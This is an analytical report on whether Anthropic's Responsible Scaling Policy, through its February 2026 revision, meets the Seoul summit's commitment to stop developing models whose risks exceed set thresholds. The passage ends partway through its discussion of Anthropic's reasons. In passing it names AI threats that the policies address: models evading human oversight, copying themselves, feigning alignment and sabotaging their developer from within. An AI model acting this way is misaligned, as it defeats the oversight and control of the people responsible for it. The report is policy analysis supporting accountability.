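# Anthropic and the Seoul commitment to stop when AI risks exceed set thresholds

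## What the fourth Seoul commitment requires (May 2024)

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are eight voluntary commitments about severe risks from the most advanced AI models. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies had agreed to them, including Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The fourth, commitment IV, covers models whose risks reach a level that the company itself has defined as intolerable. It ends with a promise not to develop or deploy such a model at all if safeguards cannot bring the risk below that level.

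In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary policy on catastrophic risk that it first published in 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that the revision dropped the company's own commitment to pause. The revision made it pressing to establish whether Anthropic promised to stop under certain conditions when it signed the Seoul commitments, and whether its policy still contains that promise. Anthropic's page of voluntary commitments, last updated on 23 July 2026, still lists the Seoul commitments and ties them to the Responsible Scaling Policy.

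### The summit and the signatories

Seoul was the second summit in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The UK government's opening-day press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists the sixteen companies. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, Zhipu.ai of China, and two from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Four more joined later. The UK government updated its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, and MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the new companies as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI.

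Each signatory's one duty with a deadline was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, graded the results in its Seoul Tracker, which the Journal of Cyber Policy covered in *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

The agreement is entirely voluntary and provides for no regulator or penalty. There was already some reason to doubt such promises. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release, but three had not done so by late April 2024, according to a Politico story cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When the magazine asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, the ministry replied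 that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

### The eight commitments

The full text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), groups the commitments under three outcomes. Commitments I to V fall under Outcome 1, the effective management of risk. Commitment VI falls under Outcome 2, accountability, and the last two under Outcome 3, transparency. In brief, the companies undertake to:

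- I. Assess a model's risks over its whole life, always before deployment and "as appropriate" before and during training, and take into account how well the safeguards work.
- II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk and monitor how close a model is to crossing them.
- III. Explain how they will choose and apply mitigations that keep risk within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
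- IV. Set out what they will do when risks reach the thresholds, up to and including not developing or deploying the model.
- V. Keep investing in their ability to do all of the above.
- VI. Adhere to commitments I to V, and assign the roles and resources this takes.
- VII. Be open with the public about how they carry out the commitments, unless openness would increase risk or expose commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.
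- VIII. Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

All eight commitments cover only frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Commitment IV therefore does not apply to a company whose models are much less capable than the most advanced ones, however dangerous the company finds them.

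### Commitment IV, sentence by sentence

A threshold is the level at which a severe risk, unless adequately mitigated, counts as intolerable. The text does not define residual risk, which ordinarily means the risk that remains after a company has applied its safeguards. Suppose a company sets a threshold at substantial help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon, and tests show that a new model without safeguards reaches it. The company then adds filters on the model's answers, tightens security around its weights, and estimates the risk again. This second estimate measures the residual risk, and under commitment IV the company's next step depends on it.

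The commitment first requires companies to set out "explicit processes they intend to follow" for a model whose risks "meet or exceed the pre-defined thresholds". A general assurance of responsible conduct would not satisfy this, nor would a threshold that the company sets after seeing the test results. Still, a company can meet this requirement by writing a document. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the whole agreement in roughly those terms, saying that the companies "commit to make responsible scaling policies". The post used the name of Anthropic's policy for all policies of this kind.

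The processes must allow further development and deployment "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". A company must therefore stop unless its assessment is favourable. "They" refers to the companies, so each company makes this assessment itself. The assessment is also a forecast, because the company makes it before it knows how well the safeguards will work in use.

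The last sentence goes beyond planning to a promise about conduct. "In the extreme", the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards that would hold its risks under the thresholds "cannot be applied". This is the only place in the eight paragraphs where "commit" appears as a verb. The promise covers development as well as deployment, so a company could not satisfy it by keeping a dangerous model off the market while continuing to train it. It applies only to the model in question, so a company that stopped work on one model could continue with others whose risks stayed below its thresholds.

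Some of the wording is unclear. "In the extreme" might restrict the promise to some further class of extreme cases, but it more likely just introduces the final step, since the condition follows in the same sentence. "Cannot" is harder to interpret, because the text doesn't specify whether it covers cases where a safeguard is technically possible but would take years or cost more than the company can afford. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* identifies another shortcoming, the lack of anything on internal deployment, which is a company's use of its own unreleased models, such as to develop further AI.

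Nothing in commitment IV or the other seven commitments releases a company from its promise if a rival is building something equally dangerous.

### Who sets the thresholds and who judges a breach

Commitment IV cannot work without II, under which companies set risk thresholds, and III, which covers the mitigations they would use to bring a risk back below those thresholds. Commitment VI adds a duty to adhere, which makes it difficult to treat IV as only a requirement to write a process down. Commitment VII gives the public some view of whether a company is following its own processes. Where secrecy is justified, the company should still share more detail with trusted actors such as its home government.

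Each company sets its own thresholds, and should do so with input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate". Anthropic's home government is the United States. The thresholds should also fit the international agreements that government has joined, and the company should explain how it chose them and give specific examples of intolerable situations. In November 2024, Anthropic (2024) linked its own policy to the Seoul commitments. It described the policy's capability thresholds as points at which a model under its existing safeguards "would present intolerable levels of risk", and listed the commitments beside them.

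Commitment IV refers to the thresholds that each company defines for itself, and the companies had agreed on no common ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* blurred this point by reporting that companies would stop at "specific agreed-upon thresholds", to be settled before the Paris summit. In a separate statement signed on 22 May, 27 countries and the European Union said they planned to work on shared thresholds. That statement mentions help with chemical or biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight as possible severe risks.

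A company has wide latitude in defining its thresholds. According to a note in the text, they can draw on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts "and/or other relevant risk factors". Defining a threshold as a capability makes the test in commitment IV harder to apply, because safeguards may make the model safer to use without making it less capable. The company then needs a further standard for deciding that the residual risk is low enough. The phrase "other relevant risk factors" might even allow a company to write a comparison with its rivals into the threshold, which would bring competition back into the decision through commitment II.

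The same note ends with the sentence "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." This rules out a threshold so vague that no one could tell whether a model had crossed it, but it doesn't specify who should be able to tell. Under commitment I, companies should consider the results of outside evaluators "as appropriate", and under commitment VIII they need only explain what role outsiders play, so a company can remain the sole judge of a breach without violating the text.

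By that standard, many of the twenty companies that signed have done poorly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve published frameworks, found commitments too vague to show whether companies had kept them. A company that adopted the best practices among its peers would score 54 percent, three times the current median. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, gives a simpler count. Of twelve policies published by December 2025, nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Only six had both, as commitment IV requires: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

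### The revision clause

The preamble allows that the companies' approaches to meeting Outcomes 1, 2 and 3, detailed in paragraphs I-VIII, "may evolve in the future", given "the evolving state of the science in this area". A company whose approach changes must "provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates".

On a narrow reading, the clause covers only methods. A company may change its tests, thresholds or safeguards as researchers learn more, but the undertakings in the eight paragraphs stay the same. The wording supports this reading, since "approaches" ordinarily refers to means and the stated ground for change is scientific. Commitment VI also supports it, because a duty to adhere to commitments I to V would mean little if each company could rewrite them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the agreement similarly describes policies that companies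 update continually and a commitment not to develop models that fail the standard. However, the summary does not discuss the clause itself, so it is weak evidence of what the clause means.

The wide reading starts from the words in brackets. Paragraphs I to VIII detail the companies' undertakings and leave their methods almost entirely to the frameworks. The "approaches" that may evolve would therefore seem to include the undertakings, among them the promise not to develop or deploy. Only the three outcomes would then be fixed. Outcome 1 requires companies to identify, assess and manage risks effectively, but does not mention stopping. On this reading, a company could drop the last sentence of commitment IV, publish the change with its reasons, and still be acting within the agreement.

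The narrow reading is more natural. On the wide reading, the most serious promise in the document would bind a company only until its next public update, and it would be strange to put so large an exception in brackets. But the agreement does include the bracketed words, and it names nobody with authority to interpret them. Even a company that relied on the wide reading would have to publish its reasons. It might also have to show that those reasons concerned science, depending on whether the opening words limit the permission or merely explain why the drafters included it.

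Two comments in the British press release could fit different readings, though neither speaker addressed the promise to stop. Anna Makanju of OpenAI welcomed the emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science", which fits the narrow reading. Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto praised "flexibility to allow for change as the landscape evolves", which could fit a broader reading because a landscape can include competitors and politics.

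### How the promise was described at the time

The UK government presented that promise as one of the main results of the summit. The body of its press release follows the commitment's text closely, including the condition that mitigations cannot keep risks below the thresholds. The summary at the top is looser, stating that companies will not develop or deploy models "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". It omits the thresholds, so a reader could easily miss that each company decides for itself what is sufficient. A day later, in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan spoke of thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models". This is narrower than what the companies signed because it leaves out development.

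Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the companies' commitments "to halt their models where they present extreme risks" until they could make them safe. This paraphrase is mostly accurate. Commitment IV can halt work already under way, because it restricts further development, and the restriction ends once adequate mitigations exist. "Extreme risks" is less exact, since the text refers to whatever thresholds a company has set, and these could be stricter or laxer than Bengio had in mind. Bengio added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany the voluntary commitment.

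No company representative in the release mentioned stopping. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, called the commitments an important step forward and mentioned rigorous policies, extensive red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and work with outside experts.

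## Anthropic's promise to pause and its Seoul Tracker grade (2023 to 2025)

Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments eight months after making a similar promise of its own. In version 1.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build stronger models "outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" for them. Anthropic rewrote the policy several times but kept this promise through version 2.2, which remained in force until February 2026. From October 2024, the promise included an exception for competitors' conduct that commitment IV does not contain.

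### How version 1.0 worked

The policy dealt only with catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly caused. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. ASL-1 was for models that obviously posed no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities that were still too unreliable to be much use to an attacker, and Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at this level. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help.

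Each level called for two sets of safeguards. Anthropic had to have containment measures against theft or escape in place before it trained a model at that level. It also needed deployment measures against misuse before anyone used the model, including its own staff. The "and/or" in the pause promise reflects this division. Anthropic would have to stop training if it lacked the containment measures, but only stop use if it lacked the deployment measures. The policy went further than the Seoul text by covering internal use.

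A pause would be of little use if Anthropic noticed the danger too late, so it planned to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which measures the computing power used in training and also counts improvements in method. It also set the tests to trigger early, with a margin of about six times. If a model becomes dangerous at effective compute C, the tests should trigger at C/6. In the worst case, a model falls just short of triggering at one test and its effective compute grows fourfold before the next. Anthropic would then catch it at 4C/6, or two thirds of C, which is still below the dangerous level.

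If a test triggered and the containment measures were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. If they weren't ready, it would pause training and investigate. It could end the pause by showing the tests had been too cautious and writing new ones, or by defining the next level and putting its containment measures in place. For a model that had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

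### The rewrite of October 2024

Version 2.0 of the RSP, the first to appear after the Seoul summit, took effect on 15 October 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable, and says it helps satisfy the Seoul commitments. Both statements recur in version 2.1 of March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), and version 2.2 of that May keeps the first. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) presents version 2.0 as more flexible but "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

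The rules underneath changed considerably. "ASL" now referred only to a set of safeguards and no longer to a class of model. What triggered a higher level was a capability threshold, an ability that Anthropic had specified in advance. Version 2.0 had two thresholds, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and one for AI research. Version 2.1 expanded them to four:

| Threshold | Ability | Safeguards required |
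|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them | ASL-3 for both deployment and security |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improving the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 for both, with details to follow |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels |
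| AI R&D-5 | Speeding up AI progress so that one year brings two years' worth at the 2018–2024 average rate | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a written case |

If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Where fixed tests had once decided this, staff would now gather the evidence in a report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, would make the final determination. They had to inform the board before deployment but did not need its approval. The default was strict, but one of the two people applying it, the chief executive, had strong commercial reasons to release the model. About once a year, an outside reviewer would check whether Anthropic had followed the procedures, but not whether it had reached the right conclusions.

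Under version 2.1, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready, Anthropic would first apply interim measures that offered the same level of assurance. If those fell short, it would withdraw the model from use and replace it with a weaker one, or delete the model's weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security standard was in place. METR credited Anthropic with conditions for halting both development and deployment because of these provisions.

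Still, the pause was narrower than the introduction suggested. Training could continue once security was adequate, even if the protections against misuse were not. That makes sense for a model that nobody outside the company can access, but it gives less protection against a model that might itself cause harm inside the company. Anthropic also expected the stronger restrictions to be "rarely" necessary. It dropped its 2023 promise about finances and instead committed to prepare procedures for a pause, rehearse them and warn internal stakeholders that one might happen.

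Anthropic relaxed two of the requirements that it had failed to meet in its policy's first year. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists a few lapses under version 1.0, all of which it considered to pose minimal risk. It had completed one round of tests three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Version 2.0 extended the testing interval to six months because three-month deadlines had led to rushed work, according to Anthropic. It also dropped the fixed margin, which Anthropic said nobody could yet predict with confidence.

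### The escape clause

Both generations of the policy contained an escape clause that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards in some cases because of what others were doing. In version 1.0, Anthropic reserved the clause for a "situation of extreme emergency". Version 2.0 used much broader wording, which Anthropic kept in a footnote to version 2.1.

| | Version 1.0 | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
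| Trigger | A clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, is scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent, and AI could help to stop it | Another developer has passed a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world |
| Justification | Defence against the catastrophe | Anthropic would add little to the existing risk |
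| Conditions | Consult governments and make the case in public as far as possible | Acknowledge the overall risk, including from Anthropic's own models, and invest significantly in making the case for US regulation |

The earlier clause was an exception for self-defence, and a careless competitor would not have triggered it. In another footnote to version 1.0, Anthropic rejected the reasoning that it would adopt a year later. It said it would ignore other companies' language models when judging how much risk its own models added, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It wrote that other models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The later versions kept this principle only for deciding whether a model counted as dangerous. They compared a model's help with weapons to what people could find online in 2023, so a rival's product could not affect that decision.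 A rival's product could, however, change the safeguards that Anthropic applied to a dangerous model.

The wider clause is hard to reconcile with the residual-risk test in commitment IV. Under the RSP, Anthropic assessed that risk indirectly, by checking whether specified safeguards were in place. It had designed those safeguards to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If Anthropic lowered them because a rival had none, the risk from its own model would rise above the level it had called acceptable. Anthropic comes close to conceding this in the footnote, where it says it would then ask the US government to bring the risk from AI systems, including its own, back "to acceptable levels".

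There are two possible defences. One is that Anthropic could perhaps have based its Seoul thresholds on marginal risk, meaning the risk that its models add to what other developers' models already pose. However, the footnote changes the safeguards and leaves the thresholds alone. The other defence is that the clause says only that Anthropic "might" lower its safeguards, and reserving the right to do so does not break a promise. This has some force against a charge of breach, and the changelogs up to version 2.2 record no use of the clause. It is weaker against the part of commitment IV that calls for explicit processes, because the process Anthropic published included a way around the limit.

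So the policy already fell short of commitment IV in October 2024, sixteen months before Anthropic dropped the pause promise. Version 1.0 did not fully match the commitment either, because it had an exception for emergencies and the Seoul text has none, but the exception was so narrow that it would hardly ever have mattered.

### The Seoul Tracker

Tyler Johnston, executive director of the Midas Project, announced the Seoul Tracker on 10 February 2025, the day the companies' frameworks were due. The tracker, a public report card, graded the commitments as the companies had written them and, where there was evidence, how they had carried them out. The nonprofit's press release of 19 February, published by the Journal of Cyber Policy, reports these results:

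- Anthropic received a B-, the highest grade of any company.
- Six of the sixteen original signatories received an F.
- Ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitments. Meta, xAI and Mistral AI were among them.

The Midas Project found every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's. It gave some credit to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for addressing the dangers that safety experts had warned about, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that only pretend to share their developers' goals.

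Anthropic's grade applies to version 2.0 of its policy, which was in force at the time and already contained the wider escape clause. It is an overall grade, so it does not show how well Anthropic met commitment IV. Ranking first among sixteen companies also does not mean much, because more than a third of them failed. Johnston advised readers not to take the grades too seriously and to treat the tracker as one opinionated take. He also said that, overall, both compliance and quality were much worse than he had hoped.

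Johnston's questions about the disclaimers in some companies' policies matter more for commitment IV than any of the grades. Google had written that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta had promised security measures only as far as they were technically feasible and commercially practicable. He asked whether the Seoul text let companies abandon their promises for such reasons, and whether policies with these disclaimers fulfilled a commitment. He suggested that such policies might be closer to Anthropic's plans for ASL-3 safeguards, which the company had openly labelled non-binding.

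Johnston was asking about Google and Meta, but the question also applies to Anthropic's escape clause. Like Google's disclaimer, the clause makes the company's safeguards depend partly on what its competitors do. Anthropic's version is somewhat stricter because it applies only when there is a serious risk to the world and commits the company to acknowledging the danger publicly. But the Seoul text contains neither exception.

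### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company's modelling suggested a user might be able to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. The safeguards included classifiers, AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous weapons-related content. Anthropic also improved its detection of jailbreaks, tricks used to get around a model's safeguards, and tightened security around the model's weights. The journalist Garrison Lovely reported on the release in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

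Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional". It had not established that the model had passed the CBRN-3 threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, which was enough under its policy to trigger the step. This is good evidence that the policy affected what the company did, at least when it could put the required safeguards in place. It is little evidence of whether Anthropic would keep its promise to pause, because the company judged that it had the safeguards ready and so never had to choose between pausing and breaking that promise.

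The safeguards were achievable partly because Anthropic had just narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release. Until then, the standard had excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and working for a state. The new version excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who had standing access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic could now meet the standard without protecting the weights against theft by these employees.

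Anthropic argued that these threats did not require such protection. It said the danger behind CBRN-3 came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. For AI R&D-4, its main concern was an AI system sabotaging the company from within. It said the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk. Anthropic published these arguments. They concern the nature of the threat, and even a narrow reading of the Seoul revision clause allows reasons of that kind.

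The timing is harder to defend, since Anthropic lowered the requirement just before it had to meet it. On its policy page, Anthropic called the change a minor revision. Outsiders could not check that description, because the policy does not give the number of employees with access or explain which systems process the weights. The change also shows that when a list of safeguards is the test of acceptable risk, a company that is allowed to shorten the list can satisfy commitment IV without making its model any safer.

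Lovely's main complaint concerned Anthropic's commitment in version 1.0 to define ASL-4, including the tests that would give early warning of ASL-4 abilities, before it first trained an ASL-3 model. This was meant to ensure that the company always knew where the next limit lay before moving towards it. Anthropic now had a model under ASL-3 safeguards, but had not published those tests or described the ASL-4 safeguards.

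An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After the article appeared, the company added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had covered the warning tests as well as the thresholds. The record supports him. The spokesperson had also named the wrong revision, since Anthropic recorded the decision to drop the promise in the changelog for version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025. Anthropic explained that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels, and said it would instead reconsider the whole list each time it upgraded its safeguards.

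Lovely's charge that Anthropic did this quietly is only partly fair. Anthropic stated the decision plainly in its changelog, and Lovely amended the article to say that a marked-up copy of the policy showed the change. But the summary on Anthropic's policy page mentions only the new commitment to reconsider thresholds, so someone who read only the summary would not learn that Anthropic had dropped an older promise. Dropping it probably did not breach the Seoul commitments. They require a company to set thresholds in advance, but do not require it to have designed the tests for the next level, and Anthropic had published the CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 thresholds before it released Claude Opus 4.

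Lovely also asked what a commitment means if a company can retract it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change the policy at any time and described the procedure for amending it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. Anthropic must also publish the new version before it takes effect. The same procedure applied to the pause promise and to a footnote about insiders. It guards against hasty or secret changes, but Anthropic or a body it created controls every step.

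## The February 2026 revision compared with the Seoul text

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic used that procedure to replace the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has two narrower promises to delay in place of the pause promise, and both depend on what competitors are doing. Commitment IV has no such condition, so in some cases Anthropic would have to stop under the Seoul text but could go ahead under its own policy.

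### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, regardless of what other developers did. It now argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society, and that no single company can control it. Version 3.0 therefore separates Anthropic's own plans, which it intends to follow whatever its competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Two of them mention Security Level 4 (SL4), a standard from the research organisation RAND for protecting model weights against state-level thieves.

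| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Significantly helping expert teams to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for better-resourced attackers, probably with security near SL4 |
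| Having enough access and skill to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, and on how Anthropic monitors them | A strong argument that the models will not do this |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up the work of top research teams | Research into stronger security, central logs of AI development, tests of Claude's behaviour, and Risk Reports | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the models' own goals, probably with security near SL4 |

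Anthropic expects to meet the first and third recommendations. At the last threshold, it says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of such advanced AI. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, point out that Anthropic gave up promises about safeguards for more capable future models but did not lower any safeguard already in use.

Version 3.0 also introduced two kinds of public document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades its own progress toward these goals. It does not treat them as hard commitments, but says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it is falling short.

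Risk Reports, due every three to six months, cover all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risks. For each type of threat, Anthropic must estimate the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It must also say whether it has crossed the thresholds, whether it meets the recommended standards, and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide whether to go ahead.

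The procedure is stricter when Anthropic makes a marginal-risk argument, which is that its models add little to the existing danger. If it uses this argument and considers the industry-wide risk high, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so their approval could be a real check, but the policy does not set a level of risk at which either body must refuse.

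### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Appendix A describes two situations in which Anthropic will delay development and deployment. Both concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models at the old AI R&D-5 threshold, able to compress two years of AI progress into one.

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
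- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk.

In a third situation, a competitor has adopted a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

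The previous policy treated uncertainty about a model as a reason for caution, whereas Appendix A removes the duty to delay when Anthropic is uncertain about its competitors. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, describes the appendix in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) as a signal of intentions and considers both its benefits and its drawbacks "pretty low".

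### A worked example

Suppose Anthropic trains a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, but Anthropic's security falls short of SL4 and it cannot make a strong argument for safety without SL4. The last assumption may not hold, because Version 3.0 describes SL4 only as a likely requirement.

| Rules | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| Version 2.2 | Restrict the model and pause training of equally capable ones until security is adequate, unless it uses the escape clause |
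| Commitment IV | Stop developing and deploying the model until it judges that the residual risk is below its threshold |
| Version 3.0, with Anthropic clearly ahead | Delay until it can make the strong argument or loses its lead |
| Version 3.0, with all rivals demonstrably safe | Delay until it matches their overall reduction of risk |
| Version 3.0, with neither true | Publish its reasoning and obtain any approvals required, but it may go ahead |

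Under version 2.2, the model would have crossed the AI R&D-5 threshold, which required at least ASL-4 security. Anthropic never fully defined that standard, but Williams and Freund equate it with SL4. Karnofsky also understood the old policy to require a pause or slowdown at this point. The escape clause could have released Anthropic from this requirement if a rival had been careless.

Commitment IV does not mention SL4, so whether Anthropic must stop without SL4 security depends on the threshold it has set. If the risk is intolerable without that security, Anthropic must stop, whatever its rivals are doing, unless it judges that some other safeguard brings the risk below the threshold.

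If Anthropic pauses under the first case in version 3.0, because it is far ahead and its security is too weak, its duty to delay ends once a careless rival catches up. It ends even though Anthropic's security is no better and the world now faces two dangerous models.

In the second case, Anthropic has to match its rivals' overall performance rather than each of their safeguards, so it might make up for weaker security with better protection against misuse.

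In the final case, at least one careless rival is close behind Anthropic. Anthropic then has neither a clear lead nor uniformly careful competitors, so neither promise applies. This may well be the most common case, since Karnofsky believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause by one of the leaders as an opportunity. He also wrote that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching this level of capability within two years.

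### Version 3.0 against each sentence of commitment IV

Williams and Freund's analysis and Karnofsky's post discuss the revision in detail, but neither they nor the comments under Karnofsky's post mention the Seoul commitments. The assessment below is therefore an interpretation of the Seoul text. The nearest comparison in the comments is with Measure 4.2 of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. One commenter notes that this measure allows a company to proceed only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. That condition resembles the second sentence of commitment IV.

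**Explicit processes.** Version 3.0 largely satisfies the first sentence. It lists thresholds in advance, requires a report on whether Anthropic has crossed them, and names the people who decide what happens next. It is less exact about the tests for whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on them.

Version 3.0 does not satisfy the second sentence, which allows a company to proceed only if residual risk stays below the thresholds. Anthropic must now estimate residual risk directly, which is an improvement on checking a list of safeguards. But the estimate no longer determines whether Anthropic may continue, except in the two situations in Appendix A. In all other cases, the company weighs risks against benefits. Another commenter on Karnofsky's post noticed that even this comparison is not binding. The chief executive and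 the Responsible Scaling Officer could go ahead even after a report that the risks outweigh the benefits.

**Not developing or deploying at all.** Version 3.0 has no equivalent of the Seoul text's third sentence, the promise to stop. Appendix A covers some of the same cases, but it lets Anthropic resume work without reducing the risk. Williams and Freund add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to implement the safeguards it still promises unilaterally.

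Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets each company set its own thresholds, and that it now regards only marginal risk as intolerable. This would bring its policy much closer to commitment IV. However, the thresholds in version 3.0 describe what models can do, not how much risk they add. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. It thus separates a model's danger from its own reasons for going ahead anyway, and commitment IV does not allow for such reasons.

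The revised policy permits Anthropic to break the promise in the third sentence, but Anthropic would break it only by developing or deploying a model whose risks it could not keep below the thresholds. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that, in his opinion, the company had not yet gone ahead with high-risk systems. Anthropic already fails to meet the second sentence, because that sentence requires the process itself.

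### The revision clause and Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's best defence is the revision clause. On the wide reading, this clause lets a company drop even the promise to stop if it publishes the change and its reasons. Anthropic published the new policy on the day it took effect, along with a long explanation. It did not say how the change affected its Seoul commitments. Neither the new policy nor the explanation mentions them, although earlier versions of the policy did.

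On the narrow reading, which allows only changes of method as the science develops, the reasons matter more, and Anthropic gave three.

The first is Anthropic's finding that tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but even an extensive laboratory trial did not clearly show that the risk was high. This is a good reason to redesign tests and thresholds but not to drop the promise to stop, because commitment IV requires a company to wait if its evidence is too ambiguous for a favourable judgement.

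The second reason was a political climate that favoured competitiveness over regulation. This has nothing to do with science, so it falls outside the narrow reading.

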